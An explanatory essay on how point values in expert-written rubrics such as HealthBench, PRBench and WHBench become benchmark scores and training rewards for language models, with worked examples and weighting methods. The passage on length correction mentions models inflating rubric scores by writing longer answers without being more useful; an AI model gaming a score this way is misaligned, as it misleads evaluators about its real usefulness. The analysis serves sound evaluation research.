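# Point values in expert-written rubrics and the professional priorities they express

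## How do points on a rubric become a score or a training reward?

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where they give markers a shared and repeatable standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces their path from there into the testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For questions in medicine, law or finance, people who work in the field often write the criteria. For example, a physician reads a patient's question, lists what a good answer should and must not contain, and gives each item a number of points. AI developers use the list to score a model's answers and assess how good the model is. They also train models on the scores, so that the models produce more of whatever earns points.

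Each item in a rubric is a criterion, a statement that an answer either meets or doesn't. Its points are its weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The person who writes the criterion and picks its weight is its author. A grader, usually another language model, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets.

A rubric author decides whether a criterion belongs on the rubric, and then how much it should count. People often treat these as one decision. A physician may be quite sure that an answer about chest pain should have a calm tone, and still think tone deserves a fifth as many points as "call an ambulance".

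### Why anyone needs a rubric

A program can check some answers easily, by comparing the solution of an equation with the known solution or by running code against its tests. Answers to most professional questions are harder to check. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces a question in which an emergency physician asks for the latest guidance on treating cardiac arrest: how deep to press the chest, how often to give drugs that raise blood pressure, and whether to put in a breathing tube early. Two very different answers could both be good, and either could be good on drugs but poor on airways. The rubric for this question has 10 criteria.

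Other ways to judge such answers have known weaknesses. Multiple-choice medical exams were the usual test for years, but models now score close to 100% on many of them, according to a LinkedIn post by Ethan Goh of Stanford quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Developers can also train a second model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to rely on surface features like length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons.

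A rubric breaks the overall judgment into small yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues call "atomic" criteria. The rubric's author still has to make the hard judgment, but does so in advance by choosing the criteria and their points.

### HealthBench

The best-known rubric of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending in a message that the model under test has to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 different criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10.

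Language models generated a large share of the conversations, and people trying to make models fail supplied others, so most are not real. OpenAI filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency before the physicians wrote any criteria. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals, global health or responding under uncertainty. Each criterion has one of five labels, which OpenAI calls axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

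Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria are shared, and 3,671 conversations use at least one of them. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

When a developer runs the test, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and no physician reads the answers. Other teams sometimes use a different grader. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4 and prints the instructions given to it. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a brief reason, but it does not set the criterion's weight. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that the fault is present.

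Several later benchmarks have a similar design. *PanCanBench* (2026), on pancreatic cancer, lets rubric writers award up to 10 points per item for clinical and informational importance and deduct up to 10 for misleading content. *ExecRubrics* (2026) lists ProfBench and PRBench as benchmarks that apply expert-written, weighted rubrics to other professional fields. In contrast, the physicians who wrote the rubrics for ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark, gave every case exactly 30 criteria, all weighted equally. Zheng and colleagues concede that equal weights do not capture how much more some clinical errors matter than others, and they leave weighting to future work.

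*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran eight models on HealthBench and dropped it from its index of medical benchmarks because it didn't distinguish the models well enough. The index kept HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built around clinicians' own queries and uses the same kind of physician-written rubric.

### From points to a score

To score one answer, add up the points of every criterion that the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divide by the sum of the positive points:

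$$s = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

The result is the rubric score, which is 1 for an answer that earns every positive point and no negative ones. Negative points appear only in the numerator, so adding a fault to the rubric lowers the worst possible score without changing the best.

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man writes that he has had tightness in his chest for an hour and asks whether it is indigestion. Two answers, X and Y, are graded against seven criteria written by a physician.

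| Criterion | Points | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Advises emergency care now | +10 | met | – |
| B. Explains warning signs | +5 | – | met |
| C. Covers medical history and medicines | +4 | – | met |
| D. Says what to do while waiting | +4 | – | met |
| E. Has a plain, calm tone | +2 | met | met |
| F. Is brief | +1 | met | – |
| G. Declares that it is indigestion | −9 | – | – |

The positive points add up to 26. Answer X tells the man in two sentences that this could be his heart and that he should call an ambulance now. It meets A, E and F and scores 13/26, or 0.50. Answer Y explains which symptoms would be worrying, discusses heart disease in the family and the tablets he takes, and tells him to sit down and rest until a doctor can see him. It never tells him to get emergency help. It meets B, C, D and E and scores 15/26, or 0.58. If Y also assured him that it was only indigestion,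 it would meet G and its score would fall to 6/26, or 0.23.

So Y scores higher than X. The scoring is compensatory, meaning that points from some criteria can make up for failing another. Only a gate, which removes or caps the score when an essential criterion fails, would prevent this.

The division also means that a point is worth less on a rubric with more positive points. In the chest-pain rubric, criterion A moves the score by 10/26, or 0.38. On a rubric with 60 positive points, the same +10 would move it by only 0.17. An author who adds positive criteria therefore makes the emergency advice count for less, even though its weight stays the same.

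A benchmark then averages the scores over all its conversations. Shi and colleagues point out that every conversation counts equally in this average, however many criteria its rubric has. Finally, the benchmark clips the average to between 0 and 1, so a model with a negative average gets zero.

Published accounts disagree about when the clipping happens, and the difference matters. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, describe clipping each answer's score. Shi and colleagues, who say they follow the official protocol, clip only the final average, and *InclusionMed* describes the same order for HealthBench Professional. Clipping only the final average seems correct.

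An example from Ravichandran and colleagues brings out what is at stake. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly, whose joint keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is dropping. The rubric has four criteria:

- telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two (+10)
- failing to direct them to emergency help (−10)
- mentioning fluids to support the blood pressure (+7)
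- giving a specific dose of the clotting factor (+8)

The company's assistant recommended fluids but neither called for help nor gave a dose, so it scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. The rubric counts the missing call for help twice, as points not earned and as points lost. If the assistant scores 0.50 on a second conversation, its average is 0.19 when you clip only at the end, but 0.25 when you clip each answer first, because the −0.12 becomes zero. Clipping early removes part of the penalty, and it gives a mildly harmful answer and a dangerous one the same score if both are below zero.

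OpenAI has since added a correction for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more without being any more useful. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, OpenAI adjusts scores on a scale from 0 to 100. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Every 500 characters beyond that lowers the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The model's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 2,775 characters, so its score fell from 40.7 to 38.4. OpenAI worked out the rates by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness. The correction doesn't change the physicians' weights.

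### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. With a rubric reward, that number is the rubric score. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and a grader scored them all. The training algorithm then compared the 16 scores and shifted the model towards the higher-scoring answers.

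Training rubrics can come directly from a benchmark, so the points physicians chose for grading one model can influence how a later one is trained. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and held back 1,000 others for testing. One version of the training used the physicians' own rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) groups HealthBench's criteria by meaning and reduces them to 29 general ones, which it uses as training rewards.

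The formula for a training reward can differ from the one for a benchmark score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward simply as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues reword criteria about faults to reward avoiding them ("avoids misinformation"), give them positive weights, and divide by the sum of all weights. In the chest-pain rubric, G would become "does not declare that it is indigestion", worth +9, and the total would rise from 26 to 35. X would then score 0.63 and Y 0.69. Declaring that it was indigestion, the worst mistake on the list, would lower Y's score by 0.26, compared with 0.35 under the original formula, even though the rubric's author had changed no numbers.

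*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes weighting, which sets how much each criterion contributes, from aggregation, which sets how the separate judgments combine. Both affect what the model learns, but the expert who wrote the rubric usually controls only the weighting.

Reducing the points to a single number also loses information. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the weighted average as its baseline and tries to improve on it, because two answers with the same total get the same reward even when they met different criteria. In the chest-pain case, an answer that only sends the man to emergency care earns 10 points, and so does one that explains the warning signs, covers his history and is brief. Training on the points alone would not teach the model to prefer the first. If X and Y were in the same group of 16, Y would get the higher reward.

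## How do authors decide what a criterion is worth?

Answer Y beat answer X because sending the man to emergency care was worth 10 points, while explaining warning signs, covering his history and telling him what to do while he waits were worth 13 together. Those numbers are invented, but whoever writes a real rubric also needs a way to choose them. Asking people for weights is called weight elicitation. Several procedures are in use, and they differ in what the author has to compare and how far apart two weights can be.

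### A free number on a scale

The simplest procedure is to let authors choose a number from a fixed scale. HealthBench's physicians gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range for its 12,337 criteria, which cover 649 open-ended questions on Chinese law. The absolute value represents the requirement's relative importance, so a fault at −8 matters as much as a merit at +8.

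Before anyone wrote a rubric, the lawyers agreed on eight "consensus standards" for recurring situations, such as an urgent deadline, missing facts or a request for help with something illegal. Each standard divides a situation into levels (a clear emergency, a possible one, no emergency) and sets out how to score each level. Several experts then independently drafted a rubric for the same question, and the team reviewed the drafts and merged them by hand. Each question went through three rounds with a different expert each time, at roughly $44 to $74 per expert.

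One published rubric scores answers on whether a man committed fraud by keeping a package. A courier leaves the package at the wrong door, and the man who finds it opens it, believing it is his. When the courier comes back the next day, the man refuses to return it. Saying this is not fraud earns 7 points, and explaining that the man had no intention of taking someone else's property when he got the package earns 8. Mentioning that keeping it may be a different crime earns 5, splitting the analysis into two stages earns 4, and calling the refusal fraud loses 5.

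The rubric gives the reason one point more than the verdict, which a law examiner may well want. But the scale doesn't define the difference between an 8 and a 7, so a second lawyer who swapped the two would have followed the instructions equally well. If two of the drafting lawyers did disagree, the merged rubric doesn't show it, because it records only one number for each criterion.

The scale also limits what an author can express. With whole numbers from 1 to 10, no merit can count more than ten times as much as another, so a physician who thinks advice to call an ambulance matters fifty times as much as brevity can't assign points that reflect this.

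Chen and colleagues tested the legal rubrics before releasing them. They had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer each question and flagged the rubric if a smaller model clearly beat a larger one or if the scores barely differed. An AI-assisted workflow then proposed repairs, which lawyers confirmed. This process can catch a vague criterion, but it can't establish whether an 8 should have been a 5, because many different sets of points would put three such unequal models in the right order.

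### A word first, then a number

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before a criterion gets its point value. The benchmark comes from Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law and the 19,356 criteria that go with them. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience.

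For each criterion, the author first picks one of six severity levels expressed in words, then a whole number from that level's range.

| Severity level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the answer fails to address the question adequately |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the answer materially better, but isn't strictly required |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Nice to have |
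| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor issue or an irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in an answer that is still generally valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

Akyürek and colleagues justify this step by saying that it encourages "hierarchical reasoning" and reduces noise and inconsistency in the weights. That is plausible, since two authors who both choose "critically important" can differ by at most 2 points. But Akyürek and colleagues don't present this as a measured result, and the step can't help two authors who choose different levels.

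An author's choice of level may determine nearly all of a criterion's point value. In a sample task, a user asks how to keep a bank's liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without having to sell assets. The rubric's author used the twenty-step scale as if it had only a few steps. Of the first eight criteria, four are worth +10 and four are worth +7, each the highest value in its level.

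In the same rubric, overlapping criteria give borrowing far more weight than the author intended. One +10 criterion requires the answer to name four steps, including secured borrowing. Two others give +7 each, one for recommending borrowing that the bank has arranged in advance and one for giving the right order in which to draw on it. An answer that never mentions borrowing therefore loses 24 points, even though the author rated the advice to borrow as only "important". *PRBench* tells authors not to write overlapping criteria, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. The haemophilia rubric had the same problem with its call for help.

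The definition of "critically important" also doesn't match how scores are calculated. An answer is supposed to fail if it misses a critically important criterion, but the score is an ordinary sum. An answer that misses a critical criterion worth +8 can make up the points by meeting two "important" ones worth +4 each, though the definitions don't strictly require either.

For *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed and edited each task, a program checked that the criteria followed the writing rules, and staff checked a random sample. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", with a short justification. They agreed 93.9% of the time.

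The 93.9% agreement figure measures whether experts thought the criteria belonged on the rubrics, not whether they agreed with the point values. According to the appendix on this check, the experts had to verify whether a criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. An expert who thought that a disclaimer deserved +2 and saw it at +9 could still mark "agree", because the disclaimer was relevant.

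Akyürek and colleagues also report that the lawyers used both ends of the scale more often than the finance authors did. Lawyers may see more things as indispensable or fatal, but the two groups wrote about different tasks, so legal questions may instead allow more fatal mistakes. Large numbers alone don't make a rubric stricter. If every criterion is worth +10, the scores are the same as if each were worth +1.

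### Labels that a program turns into numbers

An author can also stop at the word and leave the number to someone else. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues use four labels and convert them with a fixed table:

- Essential: 1.0
- Important: 0.7
- Optional: 0.3
- Pitfall: 0.9

They chose these values by hand. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from a reference answer, so a model usually also decided which criteria were essential.

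The models had also supplied numbers. Their instructions asked for 5 points for essential criteria, 3 or 4 for important ones, 1 or 2 for optional ones and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues instead used the labels, which they found easier to implement and interpret. A pitfall counts for at most two fifths as much as an essential criterion in the instructions, but nine tenths as much in the conversion table.

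In one of their examples, a 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but a safe answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm him. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and a pitfall for recommending the full amount without mentioning the risk. With the model's own numbers, the positive points add up to 22 and the pitfall is worth −1, so it moves the score by 0.05. With the label values, the total is 5.3 and the same pitfall is worth 0.9, so it moves the score by 0.17, more than three times as much.

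Gunjal and colleagues then compared this weighted sum with a single overall mark. The grader saw all the criteria and their labels together and gave the answer a mark from 1 to 10, which served as the reward. Models trained on the overall mark did best across the team's tests. The team writes that fixed weighted sums give a developer more control and are easier to interpret but "can be brittle", and it leaves the choice to practitioners.

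An overall mark still involves weights, however. The grader has to decide separately for each answer whether a missing warning outweighs three good explanations, and there is no number that a physician could dispute.

In a further test, removing the labels from the rubrics made little difference. The model trained without them scored 38.8% on held-back HealthBench conversations, compared with 37.2% for the model trained with the full rubrics. Training with only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In this training set-up, then, including the extra criteria mattered more than ranking them. But a model had written the labels, so the result is weak evidence about the value of weights chosen by a careful physician.

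### Weights on two levels

The methods described so far weight criteria one at a time, which can give too much weight to a topic with many criteria. If an author writes twelve small criteria on layout and one on whether the final figure is right, even modest points for each layout criterion can add up to more than the points for the figure. Decision analysts, who study choices with several conflicting aims, call this splitting bias: a topic gains weight when someone divides it into more parts.

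Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, set weights on two levels. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an AI agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The same 129 criteria apply to every task, except some that are used only where relevant. Finance experts sorted the criteria into 12 categories and gave each category a fixed share of the score. They also gave each criterion one of four importance levels, with base weights of 12 ("ultra important"), 5 ("highly important"), 2 ("important") and 1 ("not absolutely crucial").

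A criterion gets a slice of its category's share in proportion to its base weight:

$$w_i = \frac{b_i d_i}{\sum_{j} b_j d_j} \times W_c$$

Here $b_i$ is the base weight, $W_c$ is the category's share, and the sum runs over all criteria in the category that apply to the task. The factor $d_i$ is 1 for most criteria and 0.35 for nine of them, for a reason explained below.

The assumptions category, for example, has seven criteria and 7% of the score. One criterion requires a single labelled date that drives the whole timeline, so that an analyst can postpone a transaction by changing one cell. This criterion is highly important, with a base weight of 5, and the base weights in its category add up to 11.90 after discounts. Its weight is therefore 5/11.90 × 7%, or 2.94% of the total score. If another criterion in the category doesn't apply to a task, the remaining ones share its weight and the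 category keeps its 7%.

The category shares strongly affect the weights. Formatting has 36 of the 129 criteria and accuracy has three, so with equal weights formatting would make up 28% of the score and accuracy about 2%. The experts gave formatting 9.5% and accuracy 19%. When all criteria apply, individual weights range from 0.08% for saving the file in the right format to 10.36% for getting the final calculations right, a ratio of about 130 to 1, which is far more than a ten-point scale allows.

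Within a category, Poeltl and colleagues count an ultra important failure as 12 points and an important one as 2, so one ultra important failure outweighs five important ones. They chose this gap because they judge that an ultra important failure generally makes the workbook much less usable, while an important one only makes it worse.

The drawback is that the same importance label can be worth different amounts in different categories. The category for purpose and scope has one criterion, which gets the full 2% whatever its level. No highly important criterion on formatting can reach 2%, because it shares 9.5% with 35 others. An expert who reads only the labels would rank the criteria in the wrong order. Poeltl and colleagues say that the formula is fixed but the constants in it "were set by judgment".

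### A budget of 100 points

When the total number of points isn't fixed, an author can give every criterion a 10 without deciding which matter more. With a fixed total, the author has to take points from one criterion to give more to another. Dividing by total points creates the same tradeoff in any rubric, but an author with a fixed total sees it while assigning points.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents that do financial research out of 100 points. Finance experts write general guidance once, and language models follow it to write a rubric for each question. A model first lists what the question asks for. A program then divides the 100 points equally among these items and freezes the result while another model looks up the correct figures.

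One argument for equal shares is that a model that ranked the items by importance before doing the research would search hardest for the ones it ranked highest. In finance, the decisive fact is often recent or hard to find, so an early ranking could lead the research away from it.

The points can move afterwards. Once the research is done, a model from a different family reviews the whole rubric and may shift points, but the program accepts the change only under certain conditions:

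- the points still add up to 100
- what the question explicitly asked for keeps more than half of them
- a material finding justifies each change, and a fresh session of the model confirms the edited rubric

In a question about the retailer QVC, the user asked for two ratios of debt to earnings. The rubric originally gave each ratio 25 points, so together they made up half the total, and it gave another 25 to the earnings figure that both ratios divide by. The review raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the earnings figure to 15. An answer that gets both ratios right but shows no working now scores higher, and one that gets the earnings figure right but both ratios wrong scores lower.

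Without such rules, the drafts went wrong in both directions. On 50 questions from an existing benchmark, most drafts gave all the points to final results, while some gave at least half to the supporting steps. After review, every rubric met the majority rule. This shows only that the program enforces its rule, which rests on somebody's judgment that "more than half" is the right share.

Three analysts at the company behind the system compared 45 of its rubrics with expert-written ones, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated rubrics overall. They complained, among other things, that too many points went to a minor part of the question. Lee and colleagues say they have not yet directly measured how well the points match the scales experts use.

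### Importance compared with what?

In decision analysis, the older term for picking a number on a scale is direct rating, and the term for splitting a budget of points is point allocation. A well-known fault of both methods is that people rate how important a topic is in general and forget to consider how much the options differ on it.

The fault is easy to see when choosing a flat. You might reasonably give rent an importance of 10 and a balcony an importance of 3. Every flat on your list costs between €1,000 and €1,010 a month. If the cheapest gets full marks for rent and the most expensive gets none, a flat for €1,000 without a balcony scores 10 and one for €1,010 with a balcony scores 3. You would give up a balcony to save €10 a month, because you weighted rent by its general importance instead of by how much the rents on your list differ.

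Swing weighting bases each criterion's weight on the difference between its worst and best levels. The author imagines an option that is at its worst on every criterion and chooses which one to improve first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100. The author then rates the other swings against it and divides each rating by the total. If an author comparing flats would add a balcony first, that swing gets 100, and lowering the rent by €10 might get 10.

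In the chest-pain case, the physician starts from an answer that meets none of the six positive criteria. The first thing to fix is the missing advice to get emergency care, so the physician gives that change a value of 100. Adding the warning signs is probably worth less than half as much if the man is going to hospital anyway. The swing values below are invented, like the original points, and leave out the penalty for declaring that the pain is indigestion.

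| Criterion | Points | Share | Swing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Advises emergency care now | 10 | 0.38 | 100 | 0.67 |
| B. Explains warning signs | 5 | 0.19 | 20 | 0.13 |
| C. Covers medical history and medicines | 4 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.03 |
| D. Says what to do while waiting | 4 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.10 |
| E. Has a plain, calm tone | 2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.03 |
| F. Is brief | 1 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.03 |

The swing values add up to 150. Answer X, which tells the man in two sentences to go to hospital, now scores 110/150, or 0.73, and answer Y scores 45/150, or 0.30. The physician's medical opinion need not have changed. The original scale stopped at 10 and was applied to one criterion at a time, so nobody had to say whether warning signs, history and advice on waiting together outweigh calling an ambulance.

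Even a yes-or-no criterion, which has only one possible swing, from not met to met, can get the wrong weight if its author doesn't consider what "not met" looks like. An answer can fail the criterion "gives the correct dose" by stating ten times the right dose or by telling the reader to check the label. A physician who is asked how important doses are will think of the overdose and write +9. If nearly all the failing answers just refer to the label, the rubric penalizes a harmless omission as heavily as an overdose. Asking about the swing from not met to met would have made the physician picture the failing answer first, and perhaps split the criterion in two.

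Points for a criterion that every answer meets may reflect the author's priorities, but they don't help distinguish the answers. If the chest-pain rubric also gave +10 for replying in the man's own language, because its author thought that mattered as much as the ambulance, X and Y would both earn the points. Their scores would rise to 0.64 and 0.69, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.08 to 0.06.

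MBABench-2.0 comes closest to taking this into account. It multiplies the base weights of nine criteria by 0.35 because Poeltl and colleagues expected them to separate good agents from bad ones less well. An agent can largely meet these criteria by keeping what was already in the file it received, such as a labelled sheet of assumptions. Even so, an agent that returned the file unchanged would generally score around 50%. The main measure is instead the pass rate. To pass a task, an agent must get the final calculations right, and its workbook may fail only a few criteria at each importance level. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents passed none, which is why the paper also reports the score as a secondary measure.

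Another method is pairwise comparison, whose best-known version was developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty in the 1970s. The author compares two criteria at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the physician rates emergency care 5 times as important as warning signs and 9 times as important as brevity, and warning signs 3 times as important as brevity. These ratings aren't quite consistent, because the first and last imply that emergency care is 15 times as important as brevity, not 9. Saaty's method calculates the weights that best fit the ratings, here about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, and measures how inconsistent the ratings are. Choosing one number freely for each criterion doesn't allow this check, because the numbers can't contradict each other.

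Pairwise comparison still relies on the author's judgment of importance, so the author can still forget to picture an answer that fails the criterion. It also takes a lot of work, because a rubric with $n$ criteria has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare. That means 55 comparisons for a typical HealthBench conversation with 11 criteria and 8,256 for the full list in MBABench-2.0. At least one experiment has had a language model make the comparisons instead. Swing weighting needs only one judgment per criterion, the same as direct rating, so the number of judgments can't explain why rubric developers don't use it.

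## What do the points say about completeness, warnings, brevity and tone?

The point values in a rubric imply trade-offs that its author may never have considered. Adding up the points shows how much of one quality makes up for the loss of another. In the chest-pain rubric, sending the man to emergency care earns exactly as many points as explaining the warning signs, covering his history and being brief combined.

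Probably no physician believes this, but it follows from four numbers that each look reasonable alone.

X would score higher than Y only if A were worth more than 12 points, and the scale stops at 10. Both have the right tone, so tone doesn't affect the comparison. X then has A's points plus 1 for brevity, while Y has 13 for B, C and D.

An author who noticed this could lower the other criteria instead. With A at 10, X wins if B, C and D add up to less than 11, for example 4, 3 and 3. This fails on longer rubrics, because a positive criterion in whole points is worth at least 1, so eleven criteria at the minimum outweigh one at the maximum. At +4 each, three criteria are enough. In general, $n$ criteria worth $m$ points each outweigh an essential one worth $w$ when $nm > w$, and the usual scoring formula puts no limit on $n$.

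### The number of criteria as a weight

A theme's total weight is the number of its criteria times their average points, so it is subject to the splitting bias that MBABench-2.0 guards against. If the physician splits criterion C into "covers family history" and "covers current medicines" and gives each +4, Y earns 19 of 30 points and X earns 13. The gap between their scores grows from 0.08 to 0.20, although the physician has only described background in more detail and has not decided that it matters more. A would now have to be worth more than 16 points for X to win.

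Almost any professional rubric favours completeness over tone because completeness is easier to divide into criteria. A case may contain a dozen facts that a good answer should cover, and each can become a criterion, but it's hard to write a dozen criteria about sounding calm.

A cap on points doesn't prevent this. *PanCanBench* has one but lets the number of items vary with the question. ClinConsensus counts all 30 criteria equally, so a theme's weight depends only on how many criteria address it. Zheng and colleagues chose 30 after a pilot in which short lists missed core content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Simple cases get a larger share of criteria common to all cases, such as those on communication and safe behaviour, while complex cases get more about the particular illness. Communication and safety therefore make up more of the score in simple cases, although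 nobody assigned a weight to either.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown by label for 79 patient-facing HealthBench conversations that physicians adapted for Japan. The adaptation removed 18 criteria and added 10, so the total number hardly changed.

| Label | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 442 | 43% |
| Accuracy | 301 | 29% |
| Context awareness | 162 | 16% |
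| Communication quality | 75 | 7% |
| Instruction following | 41 | 4% |

Secondary accounts of the full benchmark give similar shares: about 39% for completeness, 33% for accuracy, 16% for context awareness, 8% for communication and 4% for instruction following.

These are shares of criteria, not of points, so they settle only some comparisons. Accuracy would have more total points than completeness if its criteria were worth over about one and a half times as much on average, which is quite possible. Communication has about a sixth as many criteria as completeness, so its criteria would need nearly six times as many points each to match the total for completeness, for example an average of 9 against 1.5. That is very unlikely on a ten-point scale, so completeness almost certainly counts for much more than communication.

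HealthBench's "completeness" label includes safety, so the points given to completeness don't show that its physicians prefer thoroughness to safety. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the label as covering essential steps, risks and next actions. It can apply to a missing family history, but also to more urgent omissions. In one of their examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and losing oxygen, and the criterion requiring an early, clear emergency referral is labelled completeness. Hisada and colleagues also found that the most severe penalties, of 8 to 10 points, fell mostly on completeness criteria.

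Giving most criteria the top weight doesn't single out the essential ones either. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning tasks* (Ismail et al., 2026) used five difficult cases with 184 criteria, which clinicians weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The 108 critical criteria make up 59% of the criteria and 70% of the points, while the ten trivial ones make up about 1% of the points. But an average case has about 154 points, so a response that misses one critical criterion loses only about 3% of them and can make up for it by meeting another.

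Overlapping criteria, like those on borrowing in the bank example, also give their shared topic more weight. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists this redundancy as one way a medical rubric can fail. The system in *CLR-voyance* (2026), a paper on hospital care decisions, removes duplicate criteria automatically.

Some of HealthBench's own rubrics had worse problems. Hisada and colleagues found one that gave both +7 and −10 for the same advice to stop a medication. They attribute this to several physicians writing criteria without reconciling them. An answer with that advice gets a net −3 from the two criteria, which matches neither physician's view.

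### A fixed table of points for women's health

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) has 47 questions on women's health, from contraception to menopause, and scores every answer on the same 23 criteria. Its weights are all in one table, so its priorities are much easier to work out than those of HealthBench, where the weights are scattered over thousands of rubrics.

Each criterion has one number for passing and another for failing. "No unsafe commission", which means that the answer recommends nothing dangerous, carries +6 or −5. The criterion that Maurya and colleagues describe as formatting carries +2 or −1. Raw totals run from −58 to +92, and a formula converts them to percentages:

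$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{raw total} + 58}{150} \times 100$$

The penalty is not an extra safeguard, because only the difference between the points for passing and failing matters. Failing the unsafe-commission criterion instead of passing it lowers the raw total by 11 points, or 7.3 percentage points, just as it would if the criterion carried +11 for passing and 0 for failing. Failing on formatting lowers the raw total by 3 points, or 2 percentage points. One dangerous recommendation therefore lowers the score by less than four formatting failures do, although its penalty is five times as large as the one for formatting.

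Adding up these distances gives each category's share of the score.

| Category | Criteria | Share of criteria | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 22% | 28% |
| Clinical accuracy | 4 | 17% | 19% |
| Completeness | 4 | 17% | 14% |
| Uncertainty and referral | 2 | 9% | 11% |
| Communication | 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 9% | 7% |
| Equity | 2 | 9% | 7% |
| Use of guidelines | 1 | 4% | 3% |

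Safety has the largest share of the points, clearly ahead of completeness, but much of its lead comes from the number of safety criteria. If the table left out the three on urgency, contraindications and dosage, and kept only those on unsafe advice and unsafe omissions, safety's share would fall from 28% to 16% with the remaining point values unchanged.

No criterion covers brevity or a kind tone. The three communication criteria cover stating the right degree of certainty, handling changing evidence and not contradicting oneself. Yet the clinicians who wrote the benchmark's reference answers were brief, averaging 94 words, while Maurya and colleagues put typical model answers at 200 to 500. It would be hard to cover follow-up, alternative diagnoses, guidelines and social circumstances in an answer as short as the clinicians', and all of these earn points.

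That mismatch may exist because different people wrote the reference answers and chose the points. Gynaecologists, surgeons and fertility nurses wrote the answers, but Maurya and colleagues don't say who chose the points, only that they reflect clinical severity, so the table can't be taken as the clinicians' joint opinion.

Maurya and colleagues' formula can give a dangerous answer a high score, although they write that their penalties ensure that a well-formatted but dangerous one "cannot score well". An answer that makes an unsafe recommendation and passes everything else scores 92.7%, above the 80% needed to count as "correct". One that fails all five safety criteria and passes the rest scores 72%, almost exactly the average score of the best model they tested.

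A dangerous answer will usually fail other criteria too. If it also gets the main conclusion wrong, contains a factual error and departs from the guidelines, its score falls to 78%, just below the threshold for "correct".

Real answers do make up for safety failures with points earned elsewhere. In tests run in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 67.1% and GPT-5.4 averaged 66.8%, but 27.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained unsafe advice or an unsafe omission, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. Mistral Large's rate was also lower than GPT-5.4's, at 30.5%, yet it ranked five places below GPT-5.4.

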